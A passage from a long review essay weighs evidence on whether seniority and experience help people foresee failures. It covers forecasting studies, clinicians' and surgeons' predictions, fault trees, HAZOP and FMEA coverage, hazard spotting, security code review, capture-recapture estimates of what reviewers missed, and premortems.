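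They also report that neither career stage, confidence nor familiarity with the topic predicted accuracy. The result for editors deserves little weight because each rated only eight pitches. With so few, luck alone would spread their scores by about 17 percentage points either side of the mean, making even a large real difference in skill hard to detect.

The answer key is a bigger problem. A pitch counted as "exceptional" if the paper behind it had appeared in a top journal. That depends on other editors' decisions and on the paper's methods and results, which the researchers had removed from the pitches. An editor with better judgment than the field would lose points whenever the field was wrong. The pitches did contain some signal, since a small language model trained on earlier publication records reached 59.2%. But the model had learned which ideas get into which journals, and it is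 unknown how closely that matches which ideas are good.

Predicting whether a published finding will hold up when the study is repeated is a better test, because the outcome can be checked and a finding that doesn't hold up is a kind of failure. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024), 98 people with research experience and 88 undergraduates estimated the chances that claims from early pandemic research would hold up. Other teams then repeated 29 of the studies, using samples large enough for the results to count. Of the estimates made after discussion, 69% of the undergraduates' and 61% of the experienced group's were on the right side of 50%.

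The undergraduates' apparent advantage came partly from being more optimistic about the claims in general, since 19 of the 29 held up. Someone who predicted success every time would have been right 66% of the time without reading anything. Correlating predictions with outcomes removes the benefit of being optimistic across the board. By that measure the experienced group did slightly better, at 0.25 against 0.18, although neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

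A safety organisation can make the same mistake. If most safeguards hold, a reviewer who approves everything will have an excellent hit rate, and may look better than one who identifies the few bad safeguards but also raises some false alarms. The experienced group in this study wasn't very senior, with an average age of 32 and more than half still graduate students. Marcoci and colleagues were therefore comparing beginners with people a few years ahead of them, which provides little evidence about veterans.

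### Does a track record do better?

Critics of seniority most often cite Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. The questions resembled those they met at work, such as whether a government would keep power or a country's economy would grow faster. Simple rules that extrapolated recent trends were more accurate than the experts. Having a doctorate, access to classified information or many years of experience made almost no difference to an expert's accuracy. The experts whom the media consulted most were, if anything, less accurate. The way experts thought mattered more, and those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who explained everything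 by one big theory.

The "newspaper readers" whom the study's experts are often said to have done no better than were mostly other experts, answering questions outside their own speciality. Undergraduates who had read a short briefing did clearly worse than both the specialists and these readers. The study is therefore evidence that specialised knowledge added little to a good general understanding of politics, but it doesn't show that people who know nothing about politics would do just as well.

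Tetlock and colleagues later led a group that won a forecasting tournament two years in a row, competing against four other university groups to predict world events. The American intelligence community sponsored the tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 of the group's forecasts, which 743 volunteers made about 199 events. Volunteers who were accurate early on tended to stay accurate, so their track records were informative. Cognitive ability, open-mindedness, political knowledge, training in probability and working in a team that shared its reasons all predicted accuracy. None of these measures rank or length of service, although people can gain political knowledge through practice. The volunteers were not a profession with a hierarchy, so the tournament does not show that seniority fails to predict accuracy.

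A track record is also more useful for choosing among some groups of forecasters than others. DellaVigna and Pope treated a single question as a track record and checked whether accuracy on it predicted accuracy on the rest. Forecasters had to predict the score people would reach when paid 4 cents per 100 points, which a careful forecaster could estimate from the results already given for 1 cent and 10 cents. Being 100 points closer on this question went with being 31 points closer on the others among online workers, but only 9 points closer among academics.

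The researchers then combined that question with measures of effort and confidence to pick out the most promising fifth of each group. The chosen students, who included undergraduates and PhD students, beat the average academic by 15%, while the chosen academics did no better than academics in general. DellaVigna and Pope's explanation is that amateurs differ from one another far more than professionals do, so selecting among them helps more.

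This qualifies the slogan about track records. An organisation that recruits forecasters from the public can gain a lot from a short test. One that wants to rank twenty qualified reviewers of fairly similar skill will need many more scored predictions to distinguish skill from luck, and may find that the reviewers differ little. In that case, seniority's failure to predict accuracy would be little reason to doubt the senior reviewers, because nothing else would predict accuracy very well either.

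Repeated forecasting doesn't by itself make someone a good forecaster. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that a panel of motivated people who forecast regularly was more accurate than others, but that people who returned to the platform repeatedly were not more accurate in general. They also found that forecasters who were accurate on one project tended to be accurate on others.

### Judgments closer to daily work

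Clinicians' judgments about patients are a more relevant test of experience than forecasts of key-presses, because making them is part of the job. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies that compared the experience of 4,607 clinicians with the accuracy of their judgments about mental health and psychological questions, including diagnosis and prognosis. Experience included education as well as practice. More experienced clinicians were slightly but reliably more accurate, with an effect size of d = 0.12.

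The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. When d is 0.12, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group is more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time. Spengler and colleagues describe the benefit as an increase in accuracy of almost 13%. That sounds much larger, but it is consistent with success rates of 47% and 53%, a gain of six percentage points, because 53 is about 13% more than 47. A later synthesis of research from 1997 to 2010, covering another 6,685 clinicians, found a similar effect of 0.16.

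Range restriction matters a good deal in this literature because most of the studies compare trained people with slightly more trained people. One of the largest effects in the first collection, a d of 1.71, came from a study that compared people with no clinical experience to people with a lot of it. With an effect that size, the experienced person would be more accurate in nearly nine out of ten such pairs. One extreme comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that most of the improvement comes early in training. Clinicians often lose touch with patients and never learn whether a prognosis was right, which may be why the later years add so little.

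Surgeons usually find out within weeks whether their predictions were right. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies in which surgeons used their own judgment to predict deaths and complications. This is about as close as the research gets to a practitioner foreseeing a failure in ordinary work. Four of the studies compared consultants, the senior grade, with trainees using the C-statistic, which is the chance that surgeons had given a higher risk estimate to a patient who later had a complication than to one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

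Consultants did better in three of the four studies. In a study of amputations across 38 hospitals, they scored 0.79 for predicting deaths within 30 days, against 0.70 for trainees, but the scores for deaths within a year were almost the same (0.73 against 0.72). Consultants had a larger advantage, 0.81 against 0.70, in predicting which patients would need another operation within 30 days, which Yang and colleagues suggest takes specialist knowledge. In two smaller studies of complications, consultants scored 0.72 against 0.56 and 0.71 against 0.62, with wide margins of error.

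The fourth study found the reverse. Consultants scored 0.76, senior trainees 0.82 and junior trainees 0.85, though two dozen surgeons made nearly all of the predictions. The study also tested feedback. Surgeons predicted complications for one set of patients, learned what had happened, and then predicted for a second set. Their score rose from 0.78 to 0.90 after this single round of feedback, a bigger difference than most of the gaps between consultants and trainees.

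Seniority also predicted accuracy in intelligence analysis. Researchers scored more than 1,500 forecasts that one strategic assessment unit had made over about six years. They reported in Policy Options that senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling events that would happen from events that would not. The researchers took this to mean that analytical experience improves accuracy, but the unit could also have promoted its better forecasters, or the weaker ones could have left. Any of these explanations would justify giving more weight to senior analysts' forecasts today, but only the first suggests that junior analysts will improve by staying.

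There is little engineering evidence of this kind. *Does Experience Influence Judgment?*, a research summary by the training company Viristar, describes a 2002 study of software maintainers. The most experienced maintainers ran into major unexpected problems as often as the least experienced, and they were no better at predicting them. However, if managers gave the veterans harder jobs, the equal rate of unexpected problems could hide a difference in skill.

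Overall, the results from daily work favor seniority more than the forecasting experiments do. They usually show a benefit, though it is usually small.

### Professionals and outsiders

None of this evidence justifies replacing professionals with laypeople. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) had 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households predict the results of a large experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate. Payment for effort and a well-chosen reference number each improved their accuracy by about as much as a university education, but the economists were still much more accurate.

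*Politicizing mask-wearing* shows a similar divide in predictions of which messages would persuade Americans to wear masks. Academics and practitioners both made smaller errors than laypeople, but age made no difference. This is roughly what one would expect if joining a profession matters more than growing older in it. The gap between professionals and the public varies. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change*, social scientists early in the COVID-19 pandemic were not much better than laypeople at predicting how it would affect society, although the public had expected them to be.

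The key-pressing experiment shows most clearly what outsiders lack. Online workers' errors were about 50% larger than the academics'. But when DellaVigna and Pope looked only at how well forecasters ranked the fifteen versions, the academics' advantage disappeared. Individuals in every group had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true order, and the online workers' average forecast reached 0.95, against 0.83 for the academics' average. The online workers knew which incentives would work better than others, but guessed too low for nearly all of them.

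Similarly, an outsider who doesn't know how often valves stick might be very bad at estimating the chance of a failure but still have a useful opinion about which safeguard is weakest. The comparison is limited, because imagining how a valve sticks takes some engineering knowledge, unlike imagining being paid to press keys.

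## Listing what can go wrong: fault trees, hazard studies and code review

The four positions begin to differ on listing failure modes. If experience works by storing patterns, as Klein holds, a veteran should write a fuller list than a newcomer. But recognition starts from a cue, and a failure mode that nobody has thought of doesn't provide one. So a veteran might name more of the familiar failures and still be poor at noticing that others are missing.

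### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that engineers begin with one unwanted outcome, the top event, and identify its immediate causes. They then look for the causes of those causes, level by level, until the tree is as detailed as they need.

Logic gates connect the levels. In the storage tank example, liquid escapes from the site only if the tank overfills, the alarm brings no response, the shut-off valve stays open and the wall fails to hold the spill. An AND gate joins these four events because all of them have to happen. The alarm might bring no response because its sensor is stuck or because an operator has muted it, and an OR gate joins those two causes because either is enough.

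Suppose the sensor is stuck 2% of the time and the alarm is muted 3% of the time. If the two are independent, the alarm is useless about 5% of the time. Suppose the engineers also forgot a third cause, an empty control room, which applies another 5% of the time. The true figure is then nearly 10%, so the tree shows about half the real risk at that gate, and the error carries into every calculation above it.

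Engineers usually multiply probabilities at an AND gate, which is valid only if the events are independent. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The electrical cables for its safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core. A fault tree that left out the fire would have made the loss of all five look almost impossible.

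### Mechanics and the car that won't start

In 1978 the same three psychologists tested whether people notice that a fault tree has gaps. They drew one for a car that fails to start, with six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

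Some people saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three of the six branches removed. The second group should have moved failures from the missing branches into "all other problems". The researchers ran the experiment with college students and then with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group and branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | What it should have been | Part of the missing share restored |
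|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The last column compares the actual rise with the rise that was needed. For the mechanics, "other" should have gone up by 38.1 points but went up by 15.5. They gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see. For instance, the fuel system's share rose from 9.6% to 22.9%, although nothing about cars had changed.

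Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. The mechanics seem to have done somewhat better than that, since they restored 41% of the missing share and students with the same pruned tree restored 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference could be partly luck. Even if the difference is real, the mechanics failed to account for more than half of the missing share after fifteen years of repairing cars.

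The experiment tested whether people can tell how incomplete somebody else's list is, which is what a senior reviewer does when signing off a hazard analysis. Participants didn't write lists of their own. The experiment measured consistency between groups, and nobody checked the estimates against real breakdowns.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. An incomplete list can therefore make the whole system seem safer. People also attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one.

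*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) later found a clearer benefit from knowledge. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they too failed to adjust completely. This result fits the mechanics' figures better than the original conclusion does.

### Why people overlook the gap

There are at least three possible reasons why people give too little to "all other problems". The missing causes may not come to mind, which psychologists call a failure of availability. If the categories are ambiguous, people may think of a missing cause but file it under one of the remaining branches. A corroded cable, for example, could count as a battery problem or a starting problem. Or people may assume that a credible expert drew the tree and would have included anything important.

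Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, separated these explanations by varying how credible the tree's source seemed and recording both which causes people thought of and which categories they put them in. Availability, or how easily causes come to mind, was a broad threat to the accuracy of the estimates, and ambiguity added to it when the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the effect, even though people had definite ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like. If that holds for safety reviews, warning reviewers not to trust the author of a hazard analysis will help little, because the missing causes will still not occur to them.

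Asking reviewers to think up some missing causes themselves can make them more confident that the list is complete. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to produce more causes gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to produce fewer. Thinking of many causes was hard, and they took the difficulty as a sign that few remained. In further experiments, this feeling influenced people with little knowledge of the subject, while more knowledgeable people went by the causes they had recalled. Knowledge therefore seems to protect people from thinking a list is complete because they have run out of ideas.

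Strigini suggests that to recognise an incomplete fault tree, an expert would need to have seen complete and incomplete trees for similar systems and learned what people typically leave out. A reviewer of storage tanks, for example, could learn that analysts tend to forget maintenance work. Nobody has yet seen a complete tree for a new technology, so nobody has had the chance to learn what analysts usually leave out.

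### Hazard studies by teams

Organisations rarely rely on one person's memory to list what can go wrong. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team looks for deviations from what the designers intended. The team divides the plant into sections, such as the pipe that fills the tank, and states how each one should work. It then applies a set of guide words to quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature, producing prompts such as "no flow", "more flow" and "reverse flow". For each deviation that could happen, the team discusses causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and recommends changes where the safeguards look too weak. For a process plant, Rausand (2005) recommends a basic team of a project engineer, a commissioning manager, a process engineer, an instrument or electrical engineer and a safety engineer. The guide words bring up some deviations that team members might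 not remember, but the members still have to think of what could cause them.

A failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, works in the opposite direction from a fault tree, starting with small failures and tracing their effects. The team maps a process step by step and lists how each step could go wrong, why, and with what result. Members score each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, on its severity, its probability and the difficulty of detecting it. They multiply the scores to get a risk priority number and recommend action, normally starting with the failure modes that have the highest numbers. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that the scores only show rank order, so multiplying them makes no mathematical sense. For example, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192 in any order, but raising severity by one point gives 256 if severity was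 the 3 and 216 if it was one of the 8s.

Feltoe (2013), writing from personal experience of how HAZOPs fail, holds the leader mainly responsible for a study's quality but adds that a badly organised company can also spoil the result. This is a practitioner's opinion, and we can't tell from it whether leaders with more years of experience produce fuller lists of hazards.

### How much the lists leave out

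Shebl and her colleagues checked two failure mode and effects analyses against real incidents. In 2009, teams at two English teaching hospitals analysed how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. A researcher who followed staff on the wards confirmed that both teams had mapped the process correctly. The teams had listed 13 (59%) of the 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. With so few incidents, the true coverage could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

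Seven of the nine missed incidents were doses that patients never received. This was the most commonly reported failure in the database, and neither team had listed it. These incidents had already happened at the teams' own hospitals, so the information existed before the teams listed failures. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need sources beyond their members' knowledge and experience.

They also sent the finished analyses to 56 other staff. Only three replied, all consultants. One pointed out that the teams had forgotten to include checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. So a senior person who had not helped to write the analyses could find gaps in them, but another of the consultants was satisfied with them as they stood.

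Coverage was similar in lung radiotherapy. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that a team at a British centre had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents, so it had anticipated 66%. Both percentages count only the incidents that staff noticed and reported. They could be too low if staff mainly report surprises, or too high if staff tend not to notice failures that the team hadn't listed.

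The evidence on HAZOPs is more indirect. In one set of about 1,000 incidents at industrial plants, 38% involved a HAZOP that was unsatisfactory or absent. That figure combines studies that overlooked a hazard with studies that nobody carried out. At the Fawley site in England, engineers repeated their hazard studies over several cycles and found fewer significant risks in the later ones. The site's explanation is that the early cycles found the big risks and dealt with them, and it has had few serious incidents traceable to the studies. But later cycles would also find fewer risks if similar people kept looking in the same way.

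Experience can lead a team to focus on familiar failures. At a training seminar described in *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, groups with limited time mostly listed the common failures they met in routine practice. Those are worth listing, but they are also the ones an organisation is most likely to know about already. One remedy is to add failures to the list as incidents reveal them. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* tested a reporting system linked directly to the FMEA database for this purpose.

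Teams that share a list of failure modes may still disagree about which ones matter most. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, two institutions scored the same 87 failure modes of a radiotherapy technique, and only six appeared in both top 20s. Two random sets of 20 would share between four and five on average. Different professions agreed more, with nine or ten in common. What people had seen at their own hospital may have shaped their rankings more than their professional training did.

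Formal training in the method made little difference to the risk scores in *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*. One group had full FMEA training and the other a short version, and their risk priority numbers differed significantly for only 5% of the failure modes, about what would be expected by chance. Everyone in the first group had three years of experience with the technology. The second group had between three and nine years, and its scores varied slightly more. But both groups were scoring failure modes that somebody else had already listed. None of these hospital studies had veterans and newcomers write separate lists, which would directly test whether experience helps people foresee failures.

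### Spotting hazards on site

Research on mining and construction comes closer to that test, because each person looks for hazards alone. In *The Impact of Job, Site, and Industry Experience on Worker Health*, Haas, Eiter and colleagues (2019) showed 49 people panoramic images of surface stone mines on a screen that surrounded them. The group included miners, safety professionals and mining engineering students. The researchers had staged 101 hazards across 24 of the images and left eight without any. Participants had up to two minutes per image and pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard.

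People with less than a year in their current job found significantly fewer hazards than the others. Accuracy rose gradually with time in the job and then fell among those with more than 20 years. The evidence for differences between the groups is a little weaker than the paper suggests. The paper gives a 1% probability that chance alone would produce differences this large, but the test statistic it reports corresponds to a probability of 2% to 4%.

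Students probably account for part of the rise, since they would tend to have spent little time in any job. If so, the result partly compares people in the trade with people about to enter it, much like the studies of professionals and laypeople. The fall after 20 years is harder to interpret. Only 12 of the 49 participants were 45 or older, so very few can have spent more than two decades in one job. Haas and colleagues suggest that eyesight and hearing may decline, or that veterans move into teaching and see fewer hazards themselves. Poor eyesight is an unlikely reason here, because the researchers screened everyone's vision.

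The kind of experience may matter as much as the amount. Haas and colleagues cite earlier research in which exploration workers found more hazards than maintenance workers, presumably because exploration takes people to more varied parts of a mine.

Experience also seems to change where people look. A review, *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*, describes research in which experienced construction workers spent more time searching for inconspicuous hazards than for obvious ones. But in *An Investigation on the Influence of Operation Experience on Virtual Hazard Perception*, three groups of workers with different amounts of experience all missed a larger share of the hazards as the images became more complex.

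All these tests need an answer key, which comes from experienced people or past accidents. Haas and colleagues chose their hazards from common citations and incidents in a regulator's database. *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (Uddin, Albert and colleagues, 2020) found that construction workers failed to recognise many of the 120 hazards that a panel of 17 safety professionals had identified in 16 images. A worker who saw a danger that all 17 professionals had overlooked would get no credit for it. The tests therefore measure how well people have learned what their industry already counts as a hazard, and can't show who would be first to notice a new one.

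### Reviewing code for security flaws

Reviewers' findings are easier to check in software, because researchers can confirm that a flaw exists. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the application carries them out. No developer found all seven, and the researchers concluded that more experience did not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate or effective. But 30 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from experience.

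Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent differences in skill may have been differences in willingness to report a possible flaw. Scoring reviewers only by the flaws they find would reward flagging everything, while punishing false alarms would teach people to keep their doubts to themselves.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews*, compared 516 code reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one. All the reviews came from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. The researchers collected the two groups separately, so these numbers don't give a catch rate. They tested which features of a review were associated with catching the defect.

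More general experience was associated with a lower chance of catching the defect. For each additional review a person had done before, the odds of catching it (the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it) fell by about 1%. If the effect were constant, 100 more reviews would multiply the odds by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. People who had done many reviews had usually also written a lot of code, so the model can't separate the effects of the two kinds of experience.

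By contrast, reviewers did better on files they had reviewed before. A reviewer who had taken part in all the earlier reviews of a file had 1.83 times the odds of one who had taken part in none. Reviewers also did slightly better when they had often reviewed the author's code. This is the narrow expertise that Kahneman and Klein would expect, and a count of years or reviews doesn't measure it.

Paul and colleagues offer three explanations for why prolific reviewers did poorly. They may grow tired and less careful, they may have less time for each review, or spotting security flaws may take a special skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. The result could also reflect the types of defect in the code they reviewed, which the model didn't include. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous but only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly, so prolific reviewers would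 look worse than they are if they tended to review code with the harder kinds of defect.

The pattern in those types resembles the fault-tree results. Reviewers generally caught defects that were visible in a few lines and missed those they could find only by running the code or understanding a larger part of the system. A missing check is harder to recognise than a dangerous function because there is no line of code to look at.

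In a later online experiment with 146 participants, most of them developers, people found missing input checks much more easily when the code showed an obvious way to attack it. Prompting them to look for the flaw also helped, although many still couldn't find it without an obvious attack. Detection also depended partly on people's security awareness and how often they reviewed code. The right kind of practice may therefore help, even if the total number of past reviews is a poor measure of it.

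### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Analysts need two separately made lists of failure modes to estimate how many are missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose that one reviewer lists 12 failure modes, another lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding the rest, the 10 on the second list are half of all the failure modes, so there are 20. The general formula is

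total ≈ (first list × second list) / number shared

which gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so they missed about 4.

With lists this short, the estimate is rough. If the reviewers had shared 5 items instead of 6, the total would be 24 and the number missed 7. The reviewers must also work separately, since the second one will share more items after reading the first one's list. (A premortem, which is another way of listing failures, normally has people write their reasons down alone before they compare them.)

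The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a failure mode whether or not the first reviewer found it. Shared training breaks this assumption. Suppose that a system has 30 failure modes, and that both reviewers took a course covering 20 of them and never learned to look for the other 10. If the first reviewer finds 12 of the 20 and the second finds 10, they will have 6 in common on average. The formula then gives a total of 20. The reviewers have found 16 between them, so they conclude that they missed 4 when they missed 14. Even without a gap in their training, they will overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low, if some failure modes are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. By contrast, if the reviewers specialise in different parts of the system, they will find few of the same failure modes and the estimate will be too high.

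A pair of veterans from the same department can therefore look more thorough than they are. If each lists 12 failure modes and 9 appear on both lists, they have found 15 between them. The formula gives a total of 16, so their combined list seems almost complete. If a newcomer replaces one of them and lists only 8, of which 4 are also on the remaining veteran's list, the new pair has found 16, one more than the two veterans, and the formula gives a total of 24.

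## Premortems and structured elicitation: method against seniority

Replacing a veteran with a newcomer helped in that example because the newcomer's list overlapped less with the remaining veteran's. People who favour method over seniority think a good procedure can provide much of the same benefit with whoever is available. In their view, a group's success at foreseeing failures depends less on who its members are than on how they are asked, whether they write before they talk, and what happens to their answers.

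The premortem is the best-known procedure for listing failure modes, but it doesn't produce probabilities. Organisations can get those from structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert judgments.

### How a premortem runs

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps. After the team hears a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends the next few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. The project manager reads out one reason, the next person reads out a different one, and they keep going round until all the reasons are on a common list. The project manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

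EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a guide by contractors who run sites for the US Department of Energy, has the facilitator describe a failure so bad that colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street. Nobody may talk during the writing, which can take 20 minutes, because in ordinary brainstorming the loudest people tend to set the direction. The guide also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely to challenge its assumptions.

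A premortem is partly meant to make failure vivid. People who believe in a plan can answer "not much" when asked what might go wrong, but if they have to assume it failed, they have to explain why. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) relates this to hindsight bias, which a premortem exploits by giving people a made-up outcome to look back on.

The other purpose is to make dissent safe, which matters most for junior people because they risk more by criticising a plan their boss likes. When everyone has to give a reason for the failure, giving one is no longer disloyal. Klein describes a team preparing software for military planners. One member had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, but in the premortem pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version, which they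 had been reluctant to mention.

McDermott (2023) describes how easily people keep concerns to themselves. In a 2022 class on premortems, Klein asked participants to comment on an agenda. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but gave Klein the benefit of the doubt and said nothing. Nobody else spoke either, which turned out to be part of the lesson.

### Where the 30% comes from

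Advocates often say that a premortem makes people 30% better at identifying the causes of failure. The figure comes from Klein's article, which cites a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining an event has already happened increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

Collins explains in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the experiment can't show that people identified causes more accurately.

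Suppose a team lists 10 reasons its plan might fail, and 4 of them are real weaknesses. A 30% longer list has 13 reasons. If the extra three are as good as the rest, the team finds about 5 real weaknesses instead of 4. If all three are padding, the team still finds 4, and the share of the list worth acting on falls from 40% to 31%. Both outcomes fit what Mitchell and colleagues found. A longer list still has some value, because the usual problem with lists of failure modes is omission, but how much depends on how many of the added reasons are real weaknesses, which nobody measured.

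Later writers have changed the claim further. EFCOG's guide says people identify up to 30% more risks. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) stays close to Klein but drops the word "correctly". *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health study, describes the 30% as a gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, although the figure originally came from a count of reasons.

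### Lower confidence

In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins published the first direct test of the premortem's effect on confidence in a plan. They had 178 university students assess a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some students did a premortem. Others critiqued the plan, listed its pros and cons, or listed only the cons, and a control group did none of these. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then thought up solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

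Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident in the plan to begin with. Nobody carried this plan out, so we don't know whether the students were. If a plan has a 90% chance of working and people give it 80%, an exercise that lowers their estimate to 60% makes their judgment worse. The recovery in confidence is just as hard to interpret, since the students may have fixed real weaknesses or only felt better for proposing something.

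Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence with 53 students who assessed a university's plan for handling a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no detectable difference between doing the premortem alone and doing it in a group, but a sample that small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

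Imagining both kinds of mistake can avoid pushing confidence in a single direction. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem prompt that requires a forecasting language model to explain first how the consensus forecast could have been much too high, and then how it could have been much too low. A review team could do the same by also imagining that a safeguard it had rejected would have worked.

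None of these experiments tests whether a premortem makes it safe to disagree. A student judging a stranger's flu plan doesn't risk offending a boss or losing a promotion. If the main benefit of a premortem is letting junior staff say what they already know, laboratory studies will miss it, and the evidence for it still consists of anecdotes like the one about the laptops.

### Longer lists, and possibly better ones

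Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) ran a study that was closer to a real review. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry to teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse, and to recommend changes.

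A panel of senior faculty members rated every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as "quality" risks. The premortem teams produced significantly more quality risks and better changes to the plan. Gallop's thesis on the same work, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests.

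The premortem teams named more of the "black swans" of the title, which are unlikely but potentially catastrophic events. The torpedo plan came from a historical case in which people had missed these risks. No other trial of the premortem has come as close to checking a list of failure modes against real failures.

There are reasons for caution. The 101 people made up only about 20 teams, and team members influence one another, so the sample is much smaller than it looks. The ratings also depend on what senior academics find plausible, and a failure that nobody has seen before may well strike them as implausible. (The check against the historical case doesn't have this weakness.)

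It is also unclear which part of the premortem helped. Keysor and colleagues cite earlier research finding that groups that brainstorm aloud generally come up with fewer distinct ideas than the same number of people working alone. If Gallop's premortem teams wrote in silence first, as Klein recommends, the silence could explain the advantage, and imagining failure might have added nothing. To separate these effects, researchers would need a third set of teams that wrote silently about what might go wrong.

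Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, describes another trial with professionals. Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) asked 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms to look for ways fraud could occur. By Dickinson's account, the auditors who used a premortem identified more risks, and better ones, than those who brainstormed.

The premortem has a smaller advantage over other methods that focus on failure. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or a worst-case scenario. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons for failure and solutions, but the numbers did not differ significantly. In a follow-up, 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. An organisation that already asks its reviewers to imagine the worst may therefore gain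 little by switching to premortems.

### Thirty-nine premortems at a nuclear site

The largest set of premortems from ordinary work comes from the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility that adopted the method soon after Klein's article appeared. EFCOG reviewed 39 of them, covering almost eight years. Participants identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, ranging from 11 to 60. A session took about three hours, including time to work out how to handle each risk.

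The teams on nineteen of the projects went on to compile a full risk register by reviewing each project activity, such as design or testing, for further risks. The registers listed 425 risks, of which 313 (74%) had come from the premortems. The 112 risks added by the later reviews were about as serious, on average, as those from the premortems.

The teams always ran the premortem first, and whichever method comes first gets credit for all the obvious risks. This weakens EFCOG's conclusion that premortems identify the vast majority of risks far more efficiently than other techniques. If the teams had started with the activity reviews, those might have supplied 74% of the risks and the premortems the rest. Premortems also missed at least a quarter of the risks that the teams eventually recorded. The later reviews used lists of topics as prompts, and by then the teams knew more about their projects.

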